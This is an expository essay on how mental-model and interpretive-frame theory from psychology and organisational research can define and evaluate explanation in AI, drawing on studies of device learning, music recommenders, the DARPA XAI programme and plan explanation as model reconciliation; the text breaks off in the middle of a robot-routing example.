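# Mental models and interpretive frames as a basis for defining explanation in AI

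## What mental models and interpretive frames are

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most of this research concerns trained models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit many examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote, as in older software. A large trained model can contain billions of these numbers, and nobody can learn why the model turned down a loan application by reading them. Engineers call such a system a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between.

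Researchers disagree about what it means to explain a black box, and many of their proposals rest on one of two ideas from other fields. A mental model, a concept from cognitive science, is a person's internal representation of how something works, which they use to reason about it and predict its behaviour. An interpretive frame, a concept from research on organisations, is the set of assumptions, expectations and knowledge, often shared by a group, through which people give meaning to events or technology.

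### The gap in the standard definition

Reviews of the field often cite Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They adapted this wording from the Merriam-Webster dictionary, and they concede in the next sentence that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive".

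Two words in the definition are unclear, "human" and "understandable". The human could be a radiologist, a rejected applicant or the programmer who built the model, and *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that one person may be able to interpret what another cannot. The definition also does not specify what understanding consists of. Doshi-Velez and Kim recognized the problem with "human" and suggested that the explanation a task needs depends on the user's expertise and the time available, which may be very short at a patient's bedside and hours or days for a scientist exploring a large data set.

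Other definitions try to specify what understanding involves. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) lists one from Miller, for whom interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and one from Kim and colleagues, for whom it is the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's decisions. A person can do one without the other. A loan officer who has noticed that the model rejects every applicant under 25 can predict many decisions without knowing whether the cause is age or something that goes along with age. An engineer can trace the cause of one rejection and still guess wrongly about the next applicant. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanation in AI-assisted decisions, cites Biran and Cotton, who count a system as interpretable if a human can understand its operations, which again leaves "understand" undefined.

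### What explanation methods produce

Most methods in use are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure explains the model's output after the fact. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it mattered to one decision. LIME does this by making many slightly altered copies of the case and recording the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and presents the formula's weights as the explanation.

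SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly. Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a 40 percent chance of repaying. For one particular applicant, knowing only income raises the figure to 60, knowing only debts lowers it to 30, and knowing both gives 55. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes after debts, so its score is the average, 22.5. Debts subtract 10 points if they come first and 5 if they come after income, so their score is −7.5. The two scores add up to 15 points, the difference between this applicant and the average one.

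A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £4,000 more.

Researchers judge all these methods on two easily confused qualities, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to the explainee, the person who receives it. An explanation that attributes a decision to the applicant's income will seem plausible to most people, but it is unfaithful if the model relied on the applicant's postcode.

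Neither quality measures what the explainee can do afterwards. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed tests that measure this. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what would have to change to produce a different one. A person who passes can answer correctly about cases the explanation never mentioned, and the theory of mental models describes what they have acquired that lets them do so.

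### Craik's small-scale model

The theory of mental models begins with the psychologist Kenneth Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). Craik started from the fact that thought can predict events. For example, an engineer can know that a bridge will bear a train before anyone has built it. Craik divided this reasoning into three steps. The engineer translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, infers further symbols from these, and translates the result back, either by building to the design or by recognising that the prediction has come true.

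Machines could already do the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like a tide, but it combined oscillations of various frequencies into one that closely matched the height of the tide at a given place. For Craik, a model is any physical or chemical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the aspects under consideration. He hypothesized that the nervous system also models processes in this way. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arise.

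Craik described the physiological evidence as scanty and warned that every working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. This warning and the phrase "aspects under consideration" both imply that a person's model of a system can be good enough for one purpose and misleading for another, so it can be judged right or wrong only for a particular use.

### Reasoning by building possibilities

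Craik had no theory of how people reason with their models. According to *What are mental models?*, an overview of the field, he thought that reasoning itself used verbal rules. Philip Johnson-Laird's book *Mental Models* (1983) replaced these rules with models. Schaeken, Breugelmans and Janssens (2014), in *Spatial Reasoning*, divide Johnson-Laird's proposed process into three stages. People first build a model of a situation in which the premises are true. They then draw a tentative conclusion from it. Finally, they search for another model that fits the premises but contradicts the conclusion, and if they find none, they accept the conclusion as valid.

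Johnson-Laird (1988), in *Reasoning by rule or model?*, tested this with descriptions of a table. The jug is on the right of the cup, the plate is on the left of the cup, the knife is in front of the plate, and the fork is in front of the jug. Only one arrangement fits:

```
plate   cup   jug
knife         fork
```

The knife is plainly on the left of the fork. Now change the second premise, so that the plate is on the left of the jug. Nothing fixes the order of plate and cup any longer, and two arrangements fit:

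```
plate   cup   jug          cup   plate   jug
knife         fork               knife   fork
```

The knife is still on the left of the fork, but a careful reasoner has to build both layouts to be sure of it, and working memory holds only so much. A further change, which puts the fork in front of the cup, makes matters worse:

```
plate   cup    jug         cup    plate   jug
knife   fork               fork   knife
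```

Here the two layouts disagree, so the correct answer is that nothing follows. Someone who stops after one layout will give a wrong answer without noticing the mistake.

The rival view, that people apply logical rules such as "if x is left of y and y is left of z, then x is left of z", makes the opposite prediction about the first two problems. In the two-layout version, a premise states where the plate is relative to the jug, but in the one-layout version the reasoner has to derive it in an extra step. Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne gave 18 adults four problems of each sort. The adults answered 70 percent correctly when one layout fitted, 46 percent when two layouts fitted and agreed, and 8 percent when the two disagreed.

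Later work supports part of this pattern. Psychology students whom Schaeken and colleagues tested without training scored 90 percent on problems with one layout, 58 percent with two agreeing layouts and 54 percent with two disagreeing layouts. The second layout again made the task harder, but disagreement between the layouts added little. Students who had watched an instructor draw every possible arrangement for two short examples did better, at 94, 83 and 77 percent. Students who had learned the logical rule instead scored only 48 percent on problems with two agreeing layouts, apparently because they saw that the rule did not apply and concluded that there was no answer. Schaeken and colleagues also mention a series of studies with mixed results. *The Predictive Power of Spatial Relational Reasoning Models* describes a competing theory, in which people keep a single verbal queue of objects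 and need mental effort to break and remake its links. The experiments are good evidence that the number of open possibilities makes reasoning hard, but weaker evidence that what people hold in their heads resembles a layout.

The theory also predicts particular mistakes. *Reasoning about possibilities* describes an experiment in which participants read two descriptions and were told that at least one was true. One description was that Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the television. Participants then learned that Jane is kneeling by the fire, and most inferred that she is looking at the television. This does not follow, because only the other description might be true, and Jane could be kneeling by the fire and looking elsewhere. Participants had pictured the case in which the first description was true and had not thought about how it could be false.

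Similarly, many different mechanisms could produce the same LIME or SHAP ranking of inputs. If Johnson-Laird is right, a reader will tend to build a mental model of only one of them and confidently use it to predict the system's behavior.

### Models of devices

Reasoning about a jug and a cup needs a model that lasts a few seconds. In the same year as Johnson-Laird's book, Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited a collection, also called *Mental Models*, about the longer-lasting knowledge that people have of electricity, motion and machines. Its opening chapter, by Donald Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, separates four things that researchers on explanation still often run together:

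| Norman's notation | What it is | Example: an AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| t | the target system itself | the agent and what it does with files |
| C(t) | the conceptual model that designers or teachers invent to represent the system accurately | the documentation |
| M(t) | the user's mental model | the belief that the agent cannot read certain files |
| C(M(t)) | the researcher's model of the user's mental model | the write-up of an interview with the user |

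Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), who are organising a workshop on *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give an example of a mistaken mental model. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list the files that their version-control software should leave alone. A user who believes that a coding agent also cannot read those files may send confidential data to an outside company. The user's mental model, M(t), differs from the actual system, t, and even flawless documentation might not prevent this.

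The last row of the table is there because nobody can observe M(t). Researchers rely instead on elicitation, meaning any method of getting people to express a mental model, such as interviews, drawings, card sorting or prediction tests. Sanchez and colleagues warn that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, and that researchers often use "mental model" interchangeably with related terms.

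Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems aloud on pocket calculators and questioned them afterwards. All were reasonably experienced, yet they mixed up the features of different machines and distrusted their own knowledge. They pressed the CLEAR button several times before each problem, even on calculators that needed no clearing. One user said that pressing another key extra times was "just a superstition, but it makes me feel more comfortable". Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that they blur into one another, and that people have little ability to "run" them. He did not think the users foolish, because pressing CLEAR too often is a single rule that works on every calculator and saves them from having to remember which machine is which. He held that a mental model must be functional but need not be technically accurate. Norman reports these observations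 without counts, but they raise a difficulty for grading an explanation by how closely the user's mental model, M(t), matches the target system, t, because a user may be well served by a model that is wrong.

The difficulty is sharper because people can know a device in two ways. A functional model covers what to do to the device and what it will do in response, while a structural model covers how it works inside. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) uses the telephone to show how strong the case against structural knowledge is, since almost everyone can place a call but very few could describe how the telephone exchange works. Kieras and Bovair ran experiments, also published in *Cognitive Science* in 1984, to find out when such knowledge is worth having.

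Forty volunteers learned to make one of the lights flash on a control panel with a power switch, a selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. They had ten procedures to learn, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half the volunteers learned them by rote. The others first studied a diagram and a text that described the panel as the controls of a "phaser bank" on the Starship Enterprise. These explained that power ran from the ship through a booster to two accumulators, and from the selected accumulator to the phasers. Both groups then had the same training.

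The group with the model learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group. Over three tests, the model group chose a correct procedure 80 percent of the time and the rote group 67 percent, though after a week the gap had narrowed to 78 and 71 percent. Kieras and Bovair had also built unnecessary steps into some procedures. A week later, the model group skipped these steps on 48 percent of the occasions when they could, and the rote group on 16 percent. But learning the model took 1,141 seconds and saved only about 760 over the ten procedures, so the model group spent more time overall. They were also more likely to wrongly give the device up as broken without pressing the firing button.

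In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures for themselves. The five with the model took an average of 7.4 actions to find their first procedure, which needs at least 7. Four of the five without it averaged 26 actions to find a procedure that needs 5. The difference disappeared with practice. Kieras and Bovair inferred that a model of a device helps only if people can use it to work out what to do.

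Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, then took the story apart to find the useful ingredient. Thirty people each received one of four preparations and tried to work the panel:

| | No Star Trek story | Star Trek story |
|---|---|---|
| Not told how the controls connect to the parts | 24.3 actions | 17.7 actions |
| Told how the controls connect to the parts | 6.3 actions | 6.3 actions |

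It helped to know which control acted on which part and where power could flow from there. The people at the top right had read about the physics of phasers at some length, but this helped them little.

The phasers did not exist. A laboratory computer behind the panel read the switches and set the lights, with no booster or accumulators involved. The explanation was false about what was in the box but right about its relation-structure, in Craik's sense, and people who believed it, or played along, made excellent predictions. It would have failed a strict test of faithfulness. The result does not transfer easily to a trained model, which has no short diagram of parts and connections, and whose users mostly need to know when to trust it rather than how to operate it. But the result does show that structural detail belongs in an explanation only when the explainee can draw a needed inference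 from it.

### From schema to frame

A mental model, as these psychologists use the term, belongs to one person, who uses it to work out how a thing behaves. It does not cover what the thing is for or whether it deserves attention. Organisational researchers needed a concept for those questions, and they too borrowed from psychology. Orlikowski and Gash (1993), in *Technological Frames*, trace the concept to the schema of Frederic Bartlett, the British psychologist who argued in 1932 that people remember by fitting new material to an organised mass of past experience. Organisational researchers turned the schema into the frame of reference, a stock of mostly unspoken knowledge that people use to give structure and meaning to ambiguous situations. They then extended it from individuals to groups.

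Orlikowski and Gash list several terms for the same broad idea, including Erving Goffman's "frames", Anthony Giddens's "interpretative schemes", Bartunek and Moch's "interpretive frames", and "mental models". Because the two traditions use some of the same terms, a reader has to look at how each author uses them. Orlikowski and Gash say they are interested in how members of an organisation assign meaning to their surroundings and tasks. Karl Weick did much to shape this interest through his work on sensemaking, the process by which people fit surprising events into a frame so that they can act.

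One of their examples shows the difference between a mental model and a frame. The executives of Facit, a maker of mechanical calculators, were so sure their product was superior that they could not acknowledge the threat from electronic calculators until the company was close to failure. They presumably understood how a calculator worked. They misjudged what the new machines meant for their business, and a better diagram of an electronic circuit would hardly have corrected that. Frames are also useful because they let people act in ambiguous situations without first questioning everything, which is also why people rarely notice their own.

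Individuals hold frames, so describing a frame as a group's requires an account of how its members share it. In Orlikowski and Gash's account, which they applied in a field study of a new groupware system, members of a group come to hold similar frames through training, socialisation and daily work together. Car designers, drivers and mechanics, for example, understand cars differently because each group deals with them differently. People share a frame if some of their core assumptions, knowledge and expectations are similar, in the way that members of a family look alike without all having any one feature in common. This definition allows for individual variation but doesn't specify how similar frames must be to count as shared, so researchers who report that two departments have different frames have had to decide that themselves.

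Research on teams uses a narrower concept, the shared mental model, which is the part of their mental models that team members have in common. An example is a surgical team's knowledge of who does what when a patient starts to bleed. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes the closely related concept of common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that let team members predict one another's actions. It holds that a machine acting as a team member must make itself observable and understandable to the others.

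## Judging an explanation by the mental model it leaves: the music recommender and DARPA studies

Kieras could tell volunteers how a control panel worked, but people who use a system that learns from examples often have to build a mental model from whatever they see. Researchers in human-computer interaction wanted to know what these mental models look like and whether explanations improve them.

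### A display on the office door

In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) put screens outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. Each screen used a colour between red and green to show an estimate of how willing the manager was to be interrupted. A statistical model computed the estimate from signals such as typing, open windows on the manager's computer and talking in the room. For three months beforehand, the software had prompted each manager hourly to report how interruptible they were, and in tests the models matched these reports 94 to 98 percent of the time.

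Eight people who worked for these managers used the screens for six weeks. None knew anything about programming or machine learning. In a series of interviews, the researchers asked them which signals the system used, how much each one mattered and how the system combined them. All eight saw the current colour, and some also saw a list of up to three signals that had contributed most to it, which is a simple feature attribution.

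The staff gradually dropped many of their wrong guesses about the signals, but they named only about two correct ones both at the start and at the end. Their reasons for ruling signals out were not always good. One person correctly ruled out cameras because they seemed "too Big Brother", and another wrongly ruled out sound because the colour had not changed after a conversation in the manager's office. The list on the screen made no measurable difference, and people who learned a new signal from it had usually forgotten it by the next interview.

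Their beliefs about how the system combined the signals hardly changed. Two people thought it followed a set of yes-or-no rules. Two thought it recognised what the manager was doing and looked up how important that was. Three thought it compared current activity with past averages, which was closest to the truth, and two of these three had never seen the list. The eighth believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. If the screen was red but the manager was free, this person assumed the manager had finished a task and not yet pressed the key. This person saw the list and took it for the manager's justification of the colour.

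With only eight people, the lack of a difference between the groups means little. The eighth person's case is more informative, because they took a fair account of the statistical model as support for a completely different mental model.

### Teaching people how a music recommender works

A proper lesson might work better than a list of signals. For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an internet radio service called AuPair, which played music by artists similar to one the user named. Users could correct it by rating songs, saying a song was too mellow, or asking it to prefer or avoid certain descriptions. Sixty-two people, only one of whom knew any computer science, used it for five days.

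Every participant had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. Thirty of them, assigned at random, had another 15 minutes on how the recommender worked. They learned where the descriptions of artists came from, how the software extracted features such as tempo from audio files, and how it judged whether two artists were similar by weighting distinctive words more than common ones.

To score mental models, the researchers asked six multiple-choice questions on the first day and again on the fifth. Each question described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and offered four actions that might achieve it. Participants also reported how many of the options they could rule out, which gave a confidence rating from 1 to 4. A correct answer counted as +1 and a wrong one as −1:

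```
score = sum over the 6 questions of (correctness × confidence)
```

The score therefore ran from −24, for someone who was always certain and always wrong, to +24. Someone with four correct answers at confidence 3 and two wrong ones at confidence 1 would score 12 − 2 = 10.

The people who had the longer lesson scored higher on both days. Five days of use did not significantly change either group's average score. But the people without the lesson became more confident, going from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and ended up about as confident as the people who had been taught.

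There is no correct answer about musical taste, so Kulesza and colleagues measured success by asking whether adjusting the radio had been worth the effort and how satisfied people were with its playlists. Neither the taught group nor people with higher final scores were significantly more satisfied. Final scores were also barely related to whether people found the effort worthwhile. But people whose scores rose more between the first day and the fifth found the effort more worthwhile, although the rise accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in their answers. The rise accounted for 6 percent of the variation in satisfaction, a relationship that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

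People whose scores rose also spent less time on the radio, and those in the taught group made more adjustments. Adjusting the radio may have taught them how it worked, rather than their understanding leading them to adjust it. Kulesza and colleagues think this less likely, because the untaught group showed no link between adjustments and improvement. Even so, AuPair never explained its choices during the five days, so the improvements that went with better results came after the explanation had ended. People who did badly on the first day also had more room to improve. The experiment shows that a short lesson can give people a more accurate mental model, but it is much weaker evidence that this model got them better music.

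Twenty-two of the 30 people who received the lesson also became more confident about using unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the other 32.

### Soundness and completeness

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows two terms from formal logic to describe how an explanation can fall short. Soundness is how truthful each part of an explanation is about the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). Replacing a complicated calculation with a few simple rules makes an explanation less sound, while describing only part of the calculation makes it less complete.

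For this study they built a recommender with two stages. It first found the 15 people, out of about 200,000 listeners on the music site Last.fm, whose listening was closest to the participant's, and collected the artists they played. Then 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo, voted on individual songs. Seventeen participants listened to up to eight recommendations with explanations on paper, and after each song they told a researcher why they thought the system had picked it. Everybody received a full list of the features the system could use. The rest varied:

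| Soundness / completeness | Explanation of the song | Similar listeners shown | Confidence figure | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | a sample of the real trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| Medium / medium | one tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | yes | no |
| High / low | a sample of the real trees | 5 | no | no |
| Low / high | a single test on one feature | 15 | yes | yes |

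A participant's mental model score was the number of correct statements they made minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. People with the fullest explanations had three of the four highest scores, and most people in the medium condition scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium condition to do best and the fullest explanations to overwhelm people.

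Completeness mattered more than soundness. People with highly complete explanations named an average of 5.5 correct features and 4.6 wrong ones, while the others named 4.3 correct and 6.3 wrong. Sound but incomplete explanations produced some of the worst mental models. Participants who received them, like everyone who saw the real trees, kept returning to the sheets that showed the trees. People who saw the trees looked at the overview only about half as often as people with the simplest song explanation. They also voiced uncertainty about twice as often as other participants.

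The low-soundness condition had the second-highest average score, even though its account of each song was drastically simplified. Participants did notice the simplification. One could not see why the explanation kept mentioning loudness, and this group trusted its explanations least. Soundness therefore seems to affect whether people believe an explanation, while completeness affects what they learn from it.

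These patterns come from four or five people per condition. The scoring may also favour completeness, since someone who has read about more of the system has more true things to mention. Kulesza and colleagues also found a slightly negative relationship between participants' scores and their satisfaction with the recommendations, which does not fit well with the hope that better mental models make users happier.

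### The scheme for the DARPA programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made users' understanding a goal of a large research programme. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) write in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* that the programme was conceived in 2015 and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to help users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. When DARPA presented the plan to industry, it listed things a user should be able to say as a result, including "I understand why", "I know when you fail" and "I know when to trust you".

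Most teams built explanation methods. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes another team that worked on psychological theories of explanation that could guide the evaluation. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) sets out the resulting scheme. Initial instruction gives the user a first mental model of the task and the system. The user then works with the system, receives explanations and revises that mental model. A better mental model leads to better performance and to appropriate trust and reliance, meaning the user depends on the system where it is dependable and not elsewhere.

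Suppose a radiologist uses a program that detects pneumonia in chest scans. An explanation shows that the program relies partly on a label that one hospital prints on its images. The radiologist's mental model of the program now includes this weakness, so they check its results more carefully on scans from other hospitals, and the radiologist and program together make fewer mistakes.

Hoffman and colleagues present this chain as a hypothesis and recommend measuring each part separately. Independent researchers judge the explanation against a checklist, and users rate how satisfied they are with it. Other measures cover the mental model, curiosity, trust and performance. One part can change without another changing. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), for example, cites work in which errors could reduce trust even when they did not harm overall performance.

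For the mental model itself, Hoffman and colleagues list eleven methods of elicitation:

| Method | What the user does | Limitation or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | talks while solving a problem | long transcripts to analyse |
| Thinking aloud with questions | also answers an interviewer | depends on the interviewer's skill |
| Retrospection | describes their reasoning afterwards, perhaps over a replay | people overestimate their understanding |
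| Structured interview | answers prepared questions | depends on the interviewer's skill |
| Card sorting | groups concepts by similarity | reveals little about processes |
| Nearest neighbour | picks the explanation or diagram closest to their beliefs | people overestimate their understanding |
| Teach-back | explains the system in their own words | explaining also improves understanding |
| Glitch detection | looks for errors in an explanation | researchers must plant the errors |
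| Prediction | predicts outputs and gives reasons | researchers must justify their choice of cases |
| Diagramming | draws the parts and their relations | takes time |
| ShadowBox | lists what is right and wrong in an explanation, then sees an expert's list | may miss much of the mental model |

To score the answers, researchers break the expert's and the user's accounts into concepts, relations and propositions, then calculate how much of the expert's account appears in the user's. In an example from Hoffman and colleagues, an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, one of which is that a magnet sits on the drive shaft. A user who states three of the propositions has covered 50% of them. This percentage suggests how complete the user's mental model is, but not how useful. A driver who knows only that the cruise control holds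 the speed until somebody switches it off can still drive well despite a low score.

Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method to elicit mental models, because the results can conflict. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Still, Hoffman and colleagues say researchers can elicit mental models from 10 or 12 participants and, if those with better mental models also perform better, measure only performance in later studies.

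*Measures for explainable AI* (2023) revises the scheme, keeping the chain as a guide to what researchers should measure but calling it "deficient" as a psychological model. One reason to doubt it as a psychological model is that people rarely make sense of a system in a fixed series of stages. They go back and forth, and they may feel satisfied while their understanding is still fragmentary or wrong.

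### Fitting data to a frame

Gary Klein, one of the scheme's four authors, had already helped to develop a theory of this back-and-forth. *Gary Klein's Data-Frame Theory* dates the theory to 2006 and describes sensemaking as a process in which people interpret data through a frame and also adjust the frame to fit the data. The frame accounts for the data a person already has and guides the search for more. *Schools of sense-making* quotes a description of Klein's frame as an individual mental model, so his frame is narrower than the shared frames of Orlikowski and Gash. Karl Weick uses "sensemaking" in yet another sense.

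A person constructs a frame from a few pieces of data, then elaborates it as more data arrive. If enough data don't fit, the person questions the frame and may replace it. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* reports that experts and novices go through the same activities. Questioning the frame is the hard part, because people can usually find a way to make the data fit. Hoffman and colleagues call the arguments learners use to protect an oversimplified understanding "knowledge shields."

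The office worker who thought the manager set the colour by hand behaved as this theory predicts. A red screen when the manager was free should have counted against this belief, but the worker assumed the manager had forgotten to press a key. The list of signals also fitted the belief. Seeing the colour change repeatedly while the manager was out of the building would have been harder to reconcile with it. An explanation meant to correct a mental model therefore has to include something the explainee cannot fit into that model, so its designer needs to know what the explainee already believes.

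### Measuring the distance to the system

Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, proposed measuring this correction. Before and after an explanation, researchers would measure the congruence between the user's mental model and the way the system actually works. The more the explanation increased this congruence, the better it would be.

They distinguish three sources of distance. A user can leave out something the system uses, include something it does not use, or connect the right elements in the wrong way. Suppose a program diagnoses diabetes from blood glucose, fatigue and the time of day. A user who thinks it uses blood glucose, fatigue and body weight has left out one element and added another. An explanation that leads the user to replace body weight with the time of day corrects both errors, but the user may still wrongly think that fatigue makes the diagnosis less likely.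 A researcher could not tell from a count of correct predictions which of these errors caused a failure.

Schrills and Franke suggest eliciting the connections with a simulated medical AI whose rules the researchers write. Participants look at patients and the AI's diagnoses, then reconstruct the rules from lists of options. A participant might choose "blood glucose is above a certain level" as the condition under which a rule applies, "the patient is tired" as the condition it checks, and "diabetes becomes more likely" as the result. The researchers then count the correct elements, missing elements and correct connections.

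This was a proposal, with no experiment to test it. It works best on systems whose rules are short and known, which need explanation least. Schrills and Franke concede that it may be impossible to extract the workings of a neural network or present them comprehensibly. In that case, researchers can still record which parts of the mental model an explanation changed, but they cannot tell whether the changes made it more accurate.

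Even for a simple machine, such as Kieras's control panel for fictional phasers, the distance depends on which description of the machine the researchers choose.

### What the DARPA teams reported

By the end of the programme, its user studies had involved 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them under supervision, according to DARPA slides from July 2021 hosted by the National Academies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse. Asking users whether they like explanations is therefore a poor way to find out whether explanations help them.

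*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that trained an AI to play the Atari game Amidar. The AI seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, and the team wanted to produce explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy", but could not get sensible ones. When they removed the enemies or moved the player to another part of the board, the AI's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule about enemies. A viewer who accepted the obvious explanation would have had a convincing mental model that worked in ordinary play but failed when the game changed.

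In the team's final study, people played a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II in which they could hand half of their soldiers to an AI. The participants had played the game for 50 to 100 hours and brought expectations from the computer opponents they knew. Druce and colleagues write of "fantastically wrong mental models" that were often hard to break. Explanations did improve both the participants' mental models and their results with the AI in this study, and the researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. The scheme worked as Hoffman and colleagues had hoped, but only after the team gave up on an earlier, more complicated version of the game because nobody could explain so much to a non-expert in about an hour.

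*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reported more mixed results from a study of 124 people using a simpler strategy game. Some participants saw maps of what the AI was paying attention to, some saw bars for the rewards it expected from each action, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone predicted 14 of the AI's decisions and then described in writing how it worked. Only the people who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw none. Predictions were erratic in every group and showed no sign of improving with practice. The combined explanation's apparent success therefore depended largely on judging understanding by the written descriptions rather than the predictions.

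Dodge and colleagues suspected that people were struggling to work out how to use the explanations. They adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which participants predict what will happen, watch it, and then discuss what happened and why. People who followed this procedure found more of the AI's reasoning errors and raised fewer false alarms than people who had the same explanations without it.

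### Whether a better mental model makes something an explanation

The studies give good reason to use mental models when judging whether an explanation has worked. Hoffman and colleagues make the stronger claim that no statement is an explanation in itself. They argue that explaining is an interaction, so whether a statement explains anything depends on the explainee's needs, knowledge and goals. This view leads easily to defining an explanation as whatever improves the explainee's mental model.

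That definition would include too much. The office worker who ruled out cameras acquired a more accurate mental model from a dislike of surveillance, although nobody had explained anything. Experiments can accidentally produce the same effect. Mueller and colleagues point out that experimental procedures often leave participants to explain the system to themselves, which improves their understanding. A participant's score may therefore rise partly because of the questions they were asked.

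The definition would also exclude too much. Participants who saw a sample of the recommender's real decision trees, but little else, ended up with poor mental models. We would naturally say that they received an explanation they could not use, just as a lesson from which nobody learns is still a lesson. Such an explanation may be worthless in practice, as a supporter of the definition could reply, but we can only call it a failed explanation if we can recognise an explanation apart from its success.

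The word "better" is also a problem, because every score in these studies compares the user's answers with a reference, such as an answer key or an expert's account. If the expert wrongly believes that the Amidar player dodges enemies, a user who learns this will get full marks for a false belief. The definition therefore still depends on faithfulness, because answers must be marked against an accurate account of the system.

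*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) starts instead from scientific explanation, which presents the causal mechanisms behind a phenomenon and not just patterns in it. Many popular methods fail this standard regardless of what their users learn, because they can highlight variables that have no statistical relationship with the predicted outcome. But a causal account of the billions of numbers in an AI system could be entirely correct and still leave its reader with no usable mental model. It makes more sense to require that a good explanation both be accurate about the aspects of the system that matter for the task and improve the explainee's mental model of them. A bank can check an explanation's accuracy before it writes to a rejected applicant, but it can check whether the explanation improved the applicant's mental model only by finding out what the applicant understood.

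## Explanation as correcting a person's model of a planner

Researchers need an exact description of a system to measure how far a person's mental model is from it. Nobody has such a description for a large trained model, but a classical planner comes with one. This kind of program searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, using a written model of its task that lists the starting facts, the goal, and each action's cost, requirements and effects. If a robot's planner picks a strange route, an engineer can trace the choice to particular lines of that model.

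In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues objected that earlier planning systems justified their plans only in terms of their own model. They called this a "soliloquy", which may help an engineer debugging the system but not someone who pictures the task differently. They proposed representing the person's mental model as a second planning model and defining an explanation as a set of corrections to that second model.

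### The definition

Let M_R be the robot's model of the task and M_H the human's. A plan π is a sequence of actions. C(π, M) is the cost of that plan in model M, which is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if the plan would fail in M. C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot chooses a plan π\* that is cheapest in its own model, and an explanation is a set of changes E that makes the same plan cheapest in the human's model:

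```
C(π*, M_R)      =  C*(M_R)
C(π*, M_H + E)  =  C*(M_H + E)
```

M_H + E is the human's model after the changes. Every change must bring M_H closer to M_R, so an explanation can only add facts that the robot's model contains or remove facts that it lacks. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if it meets the second condition, and they also allow partial explanations, which only narrow the gap between π\* and the best plan.

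They require the plan to be optimal in the human's model, not merely possible, because people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Once the plan is optimal in that model, the human has no better alternative to suggest.

### A robot that takes the long way round

Suppose a robot is searching a building after an earthquake and has to reach a storeroom. The route through the corridor would take 4 minutes and the route through the yard 9. The supervisor, who is outside, has only the original blueprint. Unlike the blueprint, the robot's model includes the rubble blocking the corridor and the rubble behind the east wall. The robot sets off through the yard, and the supervisor asks why.

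If the person learns only about the rubble behind the east wall, they still think the corridor takes 4 minutes and the yard takes 9, so the robot's plan still looks 5 minutes too long. Learning only about the rubble in the corridor is enough to explain the plan, because it tells them that the corridor is impassable and the yard is therefore the fastest route.

Now suppose the earthquake also brought down the east wall. Going through the gap would take 6 minutes, but the rubble behind the wall blocks that route too. The two models now differ in three facts:

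| What the supervisor knows | Corridor | Gap in the wall | Yard | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
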